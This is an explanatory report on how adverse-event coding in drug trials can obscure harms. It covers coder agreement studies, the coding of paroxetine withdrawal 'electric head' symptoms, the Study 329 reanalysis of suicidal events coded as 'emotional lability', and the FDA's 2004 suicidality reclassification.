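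The passage that caused the most argument concerned a patient with bleeding in the brain after a fall or a faint. The person who reported it was not sure whether the patient had hit their head. Only two of the 26 coders included all four standard terms, one of which was Head injury. Eight coders later discussed their choices in groups, and some said they never code uncertain information. Some said they would code a head injury if the suspected drug acted on the brain and could make people fall, but not if it was a blood thinner. Others insisted that the coding should be the same whatever the drug. All of them knew the official advice to code everything reported and add nothing, but that advice doesn't settle how to handle uncertain information.

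A study involving the FDA had a much more reassuring result. In *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information to the Medical Dictionary*, Brajovic, Blaser and colleagues (2018) examined codes from PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients record and discuss their illnesses. The website's medical staff assigned these codes, although Garmann and colleagues describe them as the choices of patients or their representatives. An FDA coding expert reviewed 3,234 entries, which ranged from "intercostal neuralgia" to "zombie mommy", and objected to the coding of 94 (2.9%). In 45 cases the term was wrong, in 38 it left out part of what the patient had written, and in 11 a newer version of MedDRA had a better term.

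A coder can easily give a complaint an alarming label by accident. In one of the miscoded cases, a patient complained of "irrational emotions", and the coder chose the lowest level term Mixed disturbance of conduct and emotions, which sounds reasonable. The coder's screen did not show that this term falls under the preferred term Antisocial behaviour.

### Why the figures differ so much

| Who checked the coding | What they checked | Result |
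|---|---|---|
| Two coders and a committee | Events from HIV trials | 12% differed or were inaccurate |
| Independent physicians | Codes against the original descriptions | 8% deviated |
| Researchers with a MedDRA trainer | 26 coders' answers on 11 mostly ambiguous passages | 64% did not match the standard |
| An FDA expert | 3,234 entries from a patient website | 2.9% drew an objection |

Much of the gap between 2.9% and 64% comes from differences in the material being coded. The Norwegian researchers deliberately looked for problem cases, and they say their figure does not represent everyday coding in Norway. The website's entries included many simple ones, such as "pruritis" (itching), which hardly anyone would miscode.

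The two studies also counted errors differently. In the Norwegian study, an answer counted as correct only if it matched a whole set of up to five terms. A coder who gets each term right 90% of the time, independently of the other terms, will get a set of four entirely right only 66% of the time. The FDA expert judged whether a code that somebody had already chosen was acceptable. For example, the expert accepted Foot drop for "drop foot from surgery", but noted that MedDRA had a more specific term that mentioned the operation. Two people who coded the same entries separately would probably have disagreed more often.

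Brajovic and colleagues also left out 95 entries that the expert could not assess, mostly because staff had coded them using details from private messages. In one, staff coded "shocked by electricity house" as a seizure after the patient explained the phrase. If all 95 codes had been wrong, the rate would have risen to 5.7%, which is still low.

Coders can have a low overall error rate and still miscode every case of a particular harm. Suppose a trial records 5,000 adverse events, including 20 acts of self-harm, and the coders miscode all 20 but make no other errors. Their error rate is 0.4%. Most of the events they code are headaches and nausea, so coding these correctly keeps the overall rate low even if the few events that matter most are miscoded. The overall rate also doesn't show whether errors were more common among patients on the drug than among those on placebo.

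### "Electric head"

Coding can also hide a harm when coders follow the dictionary correctly. Paroxetine, sold in Britain as Seroxat, is an antidepressant that many people find hard to stop taking. After the BBC broadcast a programme about it in October 2002, viewers sent 1,374 emails. Charles Medawar of Social Audit and Andrew Herxheimer of Oxford University read these along with 862 messages from an online discussion board. Users most often named sensations like electric shocks in the head as the characteristic feature of withdrawal. Many found them alarming and incapacitating, according to Prescrire International (2004), a drug bulletin that reviewed the work.

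British doctors and other health professionals report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator on forms called Yellow Cards. In December 2002 Medawar wrote to ask how the regulator coded "electric head". The Department of Health replied in *‘Electric head’ symptoms on withdrawal of paroxetine* (2003). The regulator's dictionary had a suitable term, "Electric shock sensation", and by September 2000 the database held 40 reports that listed it together with drug withdrawal.

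In March 2003 the Medicines Control Agency (2003), as the regulator was then called, explained that "Electric shock sensation" belonged to the broader preferred term Paraesthesia, the medical word for tingling or pins and needles. The database held the more specific term, but the agency's printed lists showed only preferred terms, so anyone who read the list for paroxetine saw paraesthesia and had to know to ask for the detail. The agency also counted the reports that used the more specific term. These reports named 23 products, and paroxetine accounted for 52 of the 110 entries, followed by venlafaxine, another antidepressant, with 23. The agency warned against comparing drugs in this way, since sales and publicity affect how often people report.

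Medawar and Herxheimer (2003), in *A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users*, found the word "electric" in 56 (4%) of 1,370 Yellow Card reports of withdrawal reactions to paroxetine. In 1993 the regulator had told doctors about the first 78 reports and listed dizziness, sweating, nausea, insomnia, tremor and confusion. It did not list electric shock sensations, although five of the 78 reports described them. Fewer reports mentioned insomnia (three), tremor (three) or confusion (two).

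They also found plain mistakes. Six reports of withdrawal symptoms were coded as "electric shock", a term for injuries from mains electricity, and four as "travel sickness". In its letter *Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which had by then replaced the earlier agency, corrected the "electric shock" coding. It defended "travel sickness" because its dictionary had mapped "motion sickness" to that term at the time. It also agreed that "paraesthesia" did not accurately describe the shocks felt in withdrawal, and promised to ask the organisation that maintains MedDRA for a better place for them.

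The product information was just as vague. The version for doctors listed "sensory disturbance" as a possible effect of stopping paroxetine, and the patient leaflet mentioned "tingling sensations". In January 2003, the regulator conceded that the wording should be more specific. *Intensive monitoring of duloxetine*, a later Dutch study of another antidepressant, describes a similar gap. The European assessment of the drug listed only paraesthesia, while two patients in the study reported electric shock sensations, one of them three days after starting duloxetine.

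Nothing in this correspondence shows that anyone chose the arrangement to protect paroxetine. The same rule applied to every other drug, including paroxetine's competitors. But the rule still made a distressing symptom look trivial, and it most distorted the information about the drugs that caused the symptom most often.

### Telling bias from error

Bias means errors that lean in one direction, and it can occur without any intent to deceive. The staff of PatientsLikeMe coded "petit mal seizure" as a seizure because broad terms help patients with similar conditions find each other, though a regulator would lose useful detail. To call a bias deliberate, one has to show that somebody chose a label because of its expected effect on the result.

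Coders who don't know who is taking the drug can't give those patients milder terms, unless a telltale side effect reveals the treatment. If the coders do know, that proves only that someone had the opportunity to favour one group. Blinded coding can still be biased, because a sponsor knows what it is testing even when it doesn't know who is taking it. If it expects the drug to cause agitation, it could tell its coders to enter every vague report of agitation as "nervousness". The coders can follow that instruction blind, and it will shrink the difference in recorded agitation between the groups. Knowing the product can also influence the choice of term without any such instruction, as it did with the Norwegian coders who would have coded a head injury for some drugs but not for others.

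Comparing the errors in the two groups gives more direct evidence. Someone who does not know the treatments must recode the events from fuller records, then count how often the original labels were wrong in each group. Fuller records can change the event counts. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, a review of how researchers use clinical study reports, describes work by Maund and colleagues on nine trials of duloxetine for depression. They found that the coded events and the narratives gave different numbers of suicide-related events, and they considered the narratives more informative. Such a mismatch shows that a table of coded events may mislead, but it does not explain why.

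Serious harms are often too rare for the comparison to rule out chance. In the invented trial with 16 cases of self-harm on the drug and four on placebo, suppose the original coders gave unduly mild terms to 12 of the 16 drug cases and one of the four placebo cases. The error rates are 75% and 25%, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so a sponsor could fairly answer that the difference might be chance. Larger numbers can rule out chance, but a real difference still does not prove intent, because the drug may produce events that are harder to recognise. Equal error rates don't rule out deliberate bias either, since a sponsor can knowingly adopt a rule that hides events in both groups.

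Medawar and Herxheimer found 35 Yellow Card reports on paroxetine coded as "non-accidental overdose", many of which could well have been suicide attempts. Companies had sent in 32 of them (91%) on behalf of doctors or other health professionals. By comparison, companies sent in 37% of the reports coded as suicidal behaviour and an average of 17% of all Yellow Cards. So large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Companies may have preferred wording that avoided the word "suicide", but they may also have heard about more overdoses, perhaps because hospitals rang them for advice. The regulator's staff, moreover, assigned the final codes. Medawar and Herxheimer could not establish why so many reports came through companies. The MHRA replied that its assessors know the two terms can describe the same reaction and consider them together.

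Written rules with a reliable date are useful evidence. If a sponsor decided before the trial to count any overdose without a stated reason as possible self-harm, and its coders applied this rule to everyone, the sponsor can't have invented it to suit that trial's results. The rule may still be a bad one. A company that has seen an unwelcome pattern in an earlier trial can write a rule for the next one with that pattern in mind. If there was no written rule, the sponsor had more freedom in coding events, but may have used it honestly. Garmann and colleagues suggest that organisations should state in advance whether, when a report is ambiguous, they would rather leave out uncertain events and miss some real ones, or include them and count some that never happened.

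The most suspicious sign is a label that changed after someone at the sponsor had seen the results. If most changes after that date made the drug look safer, and nobody reviewed the placebo group with the same care, error is a poor explanation. But late changes are often corrections. The MHRA moved the miscoded electric shock reports after outsiders complained, and PatientsLikeMe changed many of its codes after the FDA's expert had seen them. Telling correction from bias depends on whether the reviewers looked at every similar event, whether they knew which treatment each patient had received, and whether the original wording supports the new label. A label that never changed can also be misleading, because the wrong term may have been chosen at the start. The tables rarely show intent, and proving it usually takes a letter, an email or a witness.

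Evidence about motive does not settle whether a trial has missed a harm. Suppose a paroxetine trial had followed patients after they stopped treatment, and blinded coders had entered every electric shock in the head under the correct lowest level term. They would have made no mistakes and favoured neither group, but the table of preferred terms would still have listed the shocks as paraesthesia, together with ordinary pins and needles. Blinding makes errors likely to affect both groups equally, but as the misclassification formula shows, such errors still shrink the difference between the groups. An investigator who has ruled out bias can therefore still have good reason to recount the events.

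## How did suicidal behaviour come to be called "emotional lability" in Study 329?

Outside researchers published such a recount of Study 329 in 2015. In that trial, SmithKline Beecham, which later became GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested paroxetine in adolescents with depression. The company's table of common adverse events has no row for suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts. Most of these events are in a row called "emotional lability", a term that normally means rapid mood swings.

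### The trial and its dictionary

Doctors at ten centres in the United States and two in Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 between April 1994 and March 1997. Of these, 93 were randomly assigned to paroxetine, 95 to the older antidepressant imipramine, and 87 to placebo. The double-blind phase lasted eight weeks, and patients who had improved could continue for another six months. The company excluded anyone with a definite plan for suicide, a suicide attempt during the current episode of depression, or a past attempt by overdose. To find adverse events, the doctors asked an open question, such as whether the patient had felt different since starting treatment.

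The results appeared in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*, with the psychiatrist Martin Keller as first author. The article concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents, although the drug had not done significantly better than placebo on either of the trial's two main measures of depression.

The protocol called for coding by preferred term and body system but named no dictionary. According to the clinical study report, GSK's *A Multi-center, Double-blind, Placebo Controlled Study of Paroxetine and Imipramine in Adolescents* (1998), the coders used the Adverse Drug Experience Coding System (ADECS), the company's version of COSTART. ADECS is no longer available, so an outsider cannot look up which other terms the coders could have chosen.

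People who read the company's whole study report could learn that "emotional lability" covered suicidal ideation, suicidal gestures and overdoses. The report gave the number of patients as six on paroxetine, three on imipramine and one on placebo. It also described the five paroxetine patients whose events under this term were serious. Two had swallowed an unknown number of paracetamol tablets and other drugs after confrontations with their parents, much like the girl in the invented example. One had taken more of the trial medication than prescribed, one had gone into hospital with suicidal ideation, and one had heard voices and threatened self-mutilation. The trial doctors thought all five events were unrelated or probably unrelated to the drug.

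GSK printed the doctors' words next to the preferred terms in a separate set of narratives, *Appendix VII*. The patients described there were adults in other paroxetine trials, for obsessive-compulsive disorder and panic disorder, but the label is the same.

| Doctor's words | Preferred term | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal gesture | Emotional lability | Paroxetine |
| Suicidal thoughts | Emotional lability | Paroxetine |
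| Suicide attempt | Emotional lability | Paroxetine |
| Suicide attempt by drugs | Emotional lability | Placebo |

The patient with "suicidal thoughts" was a 20-year-old woman who wrote her parents a long suicide note and disappeared. The police picked her up later that day, and a psychiatric ward admitted her against her will. Her doctor and the other doctors had used plain enough words, and the meaning was lost only when someone coded them.

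The coders also gave the term "emotional lability" to a suicide attempt on placebo, which suggests that they were following the dictionary rather than protecting paroxetine. The company still chose that dictionary and could have asked for a better term. But because the label was used in both groups, it need not have distorted the comparison between them. The row in Study 329 showed six patients on paroxetine and one on placebo, though a reader would have thought it described moody teenagers.

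### How the researchers recounted the events

The recount came from the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) project, which asks sponsors to publish missing trials and correct misleading articles, and encourages outsiders to do so if the sponsors refuse. The RIAT researchers wrote to GSK in June 2013, but the company did not offer a corrected version. In later correspondence it maintained that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and denied that it was false, fraudulent or misleading.

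In *Restoring Study 329*, a reanalysis in the *BMJ*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) therefore did the coding themselves. They started with the trial doctors' verbatim terms, listed in an appendix to the study report. A research assistant who took no part in the coding copied the terms into spreadsheets and left out the treatments. Either Joanna Le Noury or David Healy then coded the terms in MedDRA, and the other checked the choices. The team added the drug names only afterwards. Most of the coding was easy, as nearly all the doctors' terms had an obvious match in MedDRA.

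The team also needed the case report forms to check whether the list was complete. GSK gave them access to about 77,000 pages through a remote computer system that displayed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The team read the forms of 93 of the 275 patients, 85 who had withdrawn from the trial and eight more who had become suicidal. This took about a thousand hours. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these forms. One form included an unexplained note that pages 114 to 223 were absent.

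Anyone could have recoded most of the events from the study report and its appendices, which GSK had put on its website. The case report forms helped with only some cases, though *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, a paper on access to trial data, credits them with allowing the team to recategorise events.

### From five patients to eleven

The count of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour depends on which version of the trial one reads:

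| Version | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The label "emotional lability" explains little of the increase. The article and the study report both used ADECS, so coding cannot explain why two paroxetine patients are missing from the article. The reanalysis added four more patients on paroxetine, one on imipramine and one on placebo. Le Noury and colleagues also took these from the study report, so events missing from the company's lists do not explain the additions either.

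The reanalysis covered a longer period. At the end of treatment, the protocol called for patients to reduce their dose over 7 to 17 days (the taper phase), and doctors spent 30 days following up patients who had stopped because of adverse events. The company had assigned some events from these weeks to the continuation phase, so the tables for the first eight weeks left them out, but the reanalysis counted them. For example, one patient attempted suicide three days after stopping the trial drug, and the company had listed the case under the continuation phase.

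The researchers also reread the reasons for leaving the trial. The company's list of withdrawals during the eight weeks had one paroxetine patient under overdose, none under suicidality and six under "intercurrent illness", meaning an illness that happens to occur during a trial. The reanalysis also listed one overdose on paroxetine, but it replaced "intercurrent illness" with specific events and gave suicidality as the reason for five paroxetine patients, two on imipramine and one on placebo. This is relabelling in the sense used earlier, and it did not involve the dictionary.

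For paroxetine against placebo, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.21 for the article's counts, 0.07 for the study report's and 0.02 for the reanalysis. With a threshold of 0.05, only the reanalysis would show a harm. Le Noury and colleagues deliberately did no such tests, arguing that a trial's statistical power is calculated for its main outcomes and that they know of no valid way to interpret significance tests on harms. Their objection is reasonable, since nobody chose this comparison before the trial, but without a test readers have no guide to how easily chance could have produced eleven against two.

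### From 265 events to 481

The total number of adverse events on paroxetine seems to follow a similar pattern. Le Noury and colleagues give 265 for the 2001 article, 338 for the study report and 481 for their own analysis. The corresponding totals on placebo are 207, 277 and 330.

The study report's total of 338 events on paroxetine is probably wrong. In the table that compares the three versions, the report's rows for paroxetine add up to 459. The printed total leaves out the 121 events in the row called "other", and the placebo total likewise leaves out 30. The imipramine total includes that row, so this looks like an addition error. If it is, the reanalysis found only 22 more events on paroxetine than the company had, and its count included 47 from the taper phase that the company may have left out.

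That is roughly what one would expect, because recoding an event only renames it. Recoding can add a few events if the original coders left some terms uncoded, as they did here. Most of the gap between 265 and 459 arose when the company's results became a journal article. The article used the common 5% threshold for reporting events. "Emotional lability", with six patients on paroxetine, just met it, while "depression", with four, did not.

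The 5% threshold also changed the comparison with placebo. In the article, patients on paroxetine had 1.2 times as many adverse events as those on placebo, after allowing for group size. In the reanalysis they had 1.4 times as many, and the study report's own figures also give 1.4 once the "other" row is restored. On this crude measure, nearly all of the difference between the article and the reanalysis came from the threshold, and the new dictionary had no effect.

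Events were also lost before any coding. In the 93 case report forms, the researchers found 159 events on paroxetine and 77 on placebo. The company's list had left out 23 of the paroxetine events (14%) and ten of the placebo events (13%). These shares are nearly the same, so the omissions made both groups look healthier without favouring the drug much. Of the missing events, 12 of the 23 on paroxetine were psychiatric, compared with four of the ten on placebo.

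These omissions and the low error rate from GSK's own audit can both be true. GSK reports that in a final audit, staff compared the database with the case report forms for about 5% of patients, chosen at random, and found an error rate below 0.5%. That rate covers the whole database, including thousands of blood pressures, test results and questionnaire scores, while the reanalysis counted only adverse events. The researchers had also picked patients who left early or became suicidal, whose records were probably longer and messier than the rest.

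### Headaches among the psychiatric events

The 2001 article had no separate category for psychiatric adverse events. It put them under "nervous system" together with dizziness and headache, which are common in any trial. The study report lists the patients for each term, and these counts add up exactly to the article's totals for the category:

| Term | Paroxetine (93) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|
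| Headache | 32 | 34 |
| Dizziness | 22 | 16 |
| Somnolence | 16 | 3 |
| Insomnia | 14 | 4 |
| Tremor | 10 | 2 |
| Nervousness | 8 | 5 |
| Hostility | 7 | 0 |
| Emotional lability | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 115 | 65 |

Per patient, the total is about 1.7 times as high on paroxetine as on placebo. Headache and dizziness make up 54 of the 115 on paroxetine and 50 of the 65 on placebo. Without them, 61 remain on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, and the ratio rises to about 3.8. Somnolence and tremor are not really psychiatric either. Dropping those too leaves 35 and 10, a ratio of about 3.3, so the difference does not depend on exactly which symptoms are counted as psychiatric.

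ADECS was not responsible for the headaches. In the study report, headache comes under "body as a whole", and someone moved it to "nervous system" for the article. The move may have been innocent, since a headache is a nervous system complaint in everyday medical thinking, and MedDRA puts it there as well. But MedDRA also has a separate class for psychiatric disorders. When Le Noury and colleagues used it, they counted 103 psychiatric events on paroxetine and 24 on placebo, about four times as many per patient. (Their count is not directly comparable with the table above, because it includes rare events and the taper phase.)

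Seven patients on paroxetine and none on placebo had an adverse event coded as "hostility". According to the study report, the term included aggressiveness and disturbed behaviour at school, and one of the seven patients had shown "anger and aggression against self". A reader counting self-directed violence would therefore have had to look under at least two terms, "hostility" and "emotional lability".

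### Ten barriers to accurate reporting

Le Noury and colleagues used their work on this trial to list ten barriers to reporting harms accurately. Five have already come up: an idiosyncratic dictionary, events that nobody transcribed, a frequency threshold, the grouping of grave events with trivial ones, and splitting, which they call dilution. They illustrate dilution with agitation, which coders might enter as agitation, anxiety, nervousness, hyperkinesis or emotional lability. The example is hypothetical, and they do not show that agitation was split this way in Study 329.

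Doctors' opinions on whether the drug caused an event can also hide harms. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, against two on placebo, but the 2001 article reported that the treating doctor had linked only one of the eleven to paroxetine. Some of these opinions are hard to take seriously. In several cases, doctors gave their opinion after learning which treatment the patient was taking. One doctor, who knew that a suicidal patient was on placebo, called the event "definitely related" to the study medication because the placebo had not worked.

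Severity can also disappear from a table. The doctors rated 32 psychiatric events on paroxetine as severe, against six on placebo. (The table in the *BMJ* has "serious" in its heading, but the text explains that these are severity ratings.)

Patients who had taken other medicines in the month before the trial reported more adverse events, whichever treatment they received. Among those who had taken none, patients on paroxetine averaged 4.7 events and patients on placebo 3.2, a ratio of about 1.5. Among those who had taken other medicines, the figures were 6.6 and 5.3, a ratio of about 1.2. The extra events make the paroxetine and placebo groups look more alike, as false cases do in the misclassification formula.

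The effects of stopping a drug are easy to leave out because they begin when the trial seems to be over. In the taper phase, the reanalysis found 15 psychiatric events, eight of them severe, among 19 patients who had taken paroxetine, and one event among nine who had taken placebo. The researchers interpret this as withdrawal from paroxetine. The numbers are small, but they fit what patients and doctors in Britain had reported about the drug.

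The last barrier on the list in "Restoring Study 329" is statistical filtering, which means dismissing a harm because the difference was not statistically significant. The paper accuses both the company and the 2001 article of this, and points out that the protocol had called for simple descriptive comparisons of adverse events. A trial of this size can easily miss a real increase in suicidal behaviour, so the lack of a significant difference would have been weak evidence of safety.

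### Objections to the reanalysis

The researchers were not neutral when they began. Some had joined the team because they doubted the 2001 article. Healy had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another member, Jon Jureidini, to analyse documents for a class action over this trial. They declared these interests and published their spreadsheets so that others could check the coding.

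Ten of the original investigators answered them four months later in *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* (Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, 2016). They quoted Jureidini's admission to a journalist that the interpretation of harms could not be wholly objective. They argued that only one of the critics had training in MedDRA, that the 93 case report forms were not a random sample, and that the original doctors had interviewed the patients face to face, while the critics had worked only from paper records. They also objected to including the taper phase, which the 2001 article had not covered.

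The objection about the sample is sound for estimates of how many events the company missed in the whole trial, but it has little bearing on the recoding, which covered every verbatim term on the company's list. The complaint about training is also fair. A second reader, John Nardo, went through the case report forms, and the two readers agreed on the coding of side effects, but the team published no measure of their agreement. A stronger design would have used several independent coders with no stake in the outcome. The researchers say the remote system gave them no way to prepare packets of records for such coders.

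Keller and colleagues state that the two people who rescored the harms knew which treatment the patients had received, while the reanalysis states that all the coding was blind, including the coding from case report forms. Leaving drug names out of the spreadsheets would have kept the coders blind for events such as headaches and nausea, but less reliably for the most serious events, because the study report describes these patients individually and names their treatment. Anyone who had studied that report beforehand, as Jureidini must have for the class action, could have recognised some of them. He did not do the coding, but the coders also knew the report well.

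Keller and colleagues also wrote that the critics had arbitrarily interpreted emotional lability as suicidality. That claim is hard to reconcile with the company's own explanation of the term. A related charge, that the critics turned ordinary respiratory symptoms into dystonia (a disorder of muscle control), also fits the totals poorly. The critics did suggest that a sore throat might be a sign of dystonia, but the number of respiratory events on paroxetine rose slightly in their recoding, from 39 to 42.

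The investigators also argued that MedDRA did not exist when they ran the trial. The company issued its study report in November 1998 and the first version of MedDRA came out the following March, so the original coders could not have been expected to use it. But the article appeared in 2001, and an author who had read the study report could have written "suicidal thoughts and overdoses" in a sentence below the table, regardless of the dictionary's term for them.

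The count of eleven depends on judgement, as the researchers admit. They say that others might classify patients 039, 089 and 106 differently, and that treating the taper phase differently would also change the figures. Patient 106 is presumably the paroxetine patient with that number in the study report, whom the company coded under hostility for becoming combative after a confrontation with a parent. If all three were on paroxetine and were excluded, eight patients would remain against two on placebo, and the p-value would rise from 0.02 to about 0.10. There would still be more cases on paroxetine, but the difference would no longer be very strong evidence by itself.

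Le Noury and colleagues also made a discretionary choice about dizziness. They placed all of it under cardiovascular events because they reasoned that the dose of imipramine was high and that it often lowers blood pressure when patients stand up. This is plausible for imipramine but less so for paroxetine. The choice helps explain why cardiovascular events on paroxetine went from 7 in the study report to 44 in the reanalysis. They say that MedDRA allows dizziness in either of two classes, although a standard table would show it only in its primary one. The choice doesn't affect the psychiatric comparison, since dizziness would be outside the psychiatric class either way, but it makes paroxetine look more harmful to the heart than the doctors' reports justify.

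The investigators also argued that this trial alone cannot settle whether paroxetine makes adolescents suicidal. They noted that in the FDA's analysis, the confidence interval for the trial's risk ratio ran from 0.42 to 33.21. That range is compatible with a drug that halves the risk and with one that multiplies it by thirty, so it gives no support to the claim that paroxetine was safe. It is a good reason to combine this trial with others.

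### The 2001 article today

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The charges included the unlawful promotion of paroxetine (sold in the United States as Paxil) for adolescents, and an allegation that the company had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article, the Study 329 paper. The journal did not add an expression of concern to the paper for another 13 years.

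On 30 September 2025 the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of doubts about an article while the journal investigates. Three weeks earlier a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, had sued the publisher, Elsevier, and the academy that owns the journal to obtain a retraction. He and Jureidini believe that the lawsuit prompted the notice, but the academy would not discuss the review. Peter Doshi, a *BMJ* editor who founded RIAT, complained that the notice does not specify the concerns. Doctors will not learn from it that "emotional lability" included overdoses.

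A judge dismissed Murgatroyd's suit in 2026. Murgatroyd was still waiting for the outcome of the journal's review when Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) appeared in April. Demasi, a critic, writes in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* that the judge found he lacked standing, meaning the legal right to bring the case. The dismissal therefore did not depend on whether the article had misreported the harms. Murgatroyd has since filed another suit, asking the court to make Elsevier show customers a corrective notice before they pay for the article.

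## How did the FDA have the suicidality events reclassified in 2004?

In 2004, the FDA commissioned a reclassification of adverse events from 25 trials of nine antidepressants, with 4,562 children and adolescents. It covered only suicidality, the agency's collective word for suicidal thoughts, preparations and attempts. Researchers at Columbia University designed the procedure, and outside experts classified the events without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

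Most of these trials were done because of a 1997 American law that let the FDA extend a company's exclusive marketing period for testing its drug in children. Laughren (2004), who led the FDA's team for psychiatric drugs, explains in *Background Comments for February 2, 2004 Meeting of Psychopharmacological Drugs Advisory Committee* that a company earned the extension by doing the studies the agency had asked for, whether or not the drug worked. He writes that the trial doctors relied partly on general questions such as "how have things been", and that each company coded suicidal events in its own way. FDA staff reviewed the results over several years without noticing a risk. Then the reviewer of the paroxetine trials found suicidal events coded under "emotional lability", and the agency asked GSK to list them separately. GSK's response in May 2003 suggested a higher risk on the drug, so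 the FDA asked the makers of the other eight antidepressants for similar counts.

### A slap in the face

The counts were hard to interpret. Psychiatric News' *Data Fail to Answer Key Question About SSRIs’ Suicide Risk* reports the examples Laughren gave the FDA's advisers in February 2004. One company had counted a girl as having attempted suicide because she slapped herself in the face. A child who got angry and banged his head against a wall twice was classified as "possibly suicide-related". Six patients were listed as having "minor self-mutilation", with no mention of what they had done. But a boy who stabbed himself in the neck with a pencil, frustrated by a school test, was listed under accidental injury. Laughren thought this might really have been an accident, but the case suggested that someone should read all the reports of accidental injuries.

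The slap may have got its label because the record described it as "auto-mutilation", which sounds much worse. The trial doctors' labels could be just as misleading. A ten-year-old tried to hang himself after a dispute with his father, and the doctor called this a personality disorder. Another patient impulsively took 11 tablets and went to school, and the doctor called the overdose a medication error.

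The companies had some excuse for reporting too many suicide attempts. GSK had sorted its events into "possibly suicide-related" and "suicide attempts", and had defined the second group as behaviour it considered self-harm, whether or not the person wished to die. The FDA asked the other companies for the same two groups. According to *Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)* (Posner, Oquendo and colleagues, 2007), the main account of the reclassification, the agency gave them no criteria for either. A company that counted every cut wrist as a suicide attempt therefore had no better definition to follow.

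Some critics of the FDA and the drug companies thought the data were already clear and needed no further study. Laughren replied in his memo that a mistake in either direction would do harm, because doctors might think the drugs safer than they were or depressed children might lose a useful treatment. The examples support him at least on the need to recount, since a total that includes a slap and may omit a stabbing is a poor basis for judging whether the drugs are dangerous. The FDA (2004) acknowledged, when it announced the advisers' next meeting, that the first risk figures, which they had seen in February, still relied on the companies' labels. Laughren (2004) reports in *Overview for September 13 & 14, 2004 Meeting* that the advisers generally endorsed the plan to have experts reclassify the events.

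### From 114 events to 427

The companies first searched their trial databases for event labels containing strings of letters such as "suic", "overdos", "attempt", "cut", "hang", "jump" and "slash". They could discard obvious false matches, such as "gas" in "gastrointestinal". The search found 114 possibly suicidal events, and the companies considered 87 of them suicide attempts.

Such a search depends on the wording of the label. It would have found the girl in the invented example if her doctor had written "overdose", but not if he had written "took 12 tablets after row with mother". The search could also have missed the boy with the pencil, because the published list of strings does not include "stab".

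The FDA therefore widened the search to all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious adverse events, whatever their labels. This brought the total to 427.

The 313 extra events also made the review fairer. If the experts had received only the original 114, they would have known that a company already suspected each one. Mixing in falls, infections and other ordinary events hid which ones the companies had flagged. The FDA's *Background Information on the Suicidality Classification Project*, published in March 2004 before the results were in, gives both this and the chance of finding missed cases as reasons for the wider search.

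For each event, the companies wrote a narrative from the case report forms and other sources, such as hospital records. Where they had the information, they included the patient's age and sex, recent stresses, any earlier suicidal behaviour and any suicides in the family. Many narratives did not include whether the patient had wanted to die. The experts were independent of the companies but had to rely on the companies' narratives.

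### What the experts could see

Before the experts saw the narratives, the FDA removed the treatment, the drug and company names, and the patient's identification number and main diagnosis. It also removed every other medicine the patient was taking, because a medicine prescribed for a typical side effect can reveal which drug caused it. The Columbia team then removed the trial doctor's label, the company's preferred term and the note of whether the event was serious. That note could have been a clue, since some companies treated anything related to suicide as serious by definition.

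These precautions went further than those in the recount of Study 329, whose coders already knew the company's report on the trial. The experts in the FDA's project had not worked on any of the trials and were not employed by Columbia. Neither they nor the Columbia team would analyse the results, so they never had to compare drug with placebo. The definitions were fixed before anyone reviewed the events.

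Nine specialists in suicide rated the events separately after a training call and some practice cases. Three of them rated each of the 427 events. The trios changed from one event to the next, which spread the work and kept any one trio from deciding a large share of the cases. Three ratings per event works out to about 140 events per expert, though Posner and colleagues put the figure at around 125. The experts could ask a trainer at Columbia how the scheme worked, but could not discuss particular events with anyone.

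If the three ratings differed, the experts received the narrative again and could reconsider. If they still disagreed, they discussed the event in a conference call led by another expert. An event they could not agree on would have been classed as indeterminate, but they always reached agreement. Sometimes the outvoted expert persuaded the other two. The argument may have been good, or the expert may just have been forceful, but the initial ratings differed for only 61 events, about one in seven, so the discussions could not have changed most of the results.

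### The eight categories

The scheme is now called the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA). It has eight categories, which the FDA combined into broader groups for its analysis.

| Category | What it covers | FDA's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Completed suicide | A death from self-injury with at least some intent to die | Definitely suicidal |
| Suicide attempt | Self-injurious behaviour with at least some intent to die, even if it causes no injury | Definitely suicidal |
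| Preparatory acts | Steps towards an attempt that go beyond words, such as picking up a knife and then stopping | Definitely suicidal |
| Suicidal ideation | A wish to be dead, or thoughts of killing oneself | Definitely suicidal |
| Self-injurious behaviour, intent unknown | Deliberate self-harm for which the expert cannot infer a motive | Possibly suicidal |
| Not enough information | Reason to suspect self-harm or suicidality, but too little detail to tell | Possibly suicidal |
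| Self-injurious behaviour, no suicidal intent | Self-harm for another purpose, such as relief from distress | Not suicidal |
| Other | Accidents and other medical or psychiatric events | Not suicidal |

None of the children and adolescents in these trials killed themselves, so the first category stayed empty.

The hardest decisions concerned intent. If a patient's intent was missing from the narrative, unclear or denied, the experts could infer it from "clinically impressive" circumstances. This meant an act, such as a gunshot to the head, that was so dangerous and so clearly deliberate that only suicidal intent was believable. Without such circumstances, they needed two smaller pieces of evidence, such as the method, the number of pills, the place of a cut on the body, an earlier attempt or episode of self-harm, or suicidal behaviour in the family. The experts had to judge what was probable,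 not merely possible.

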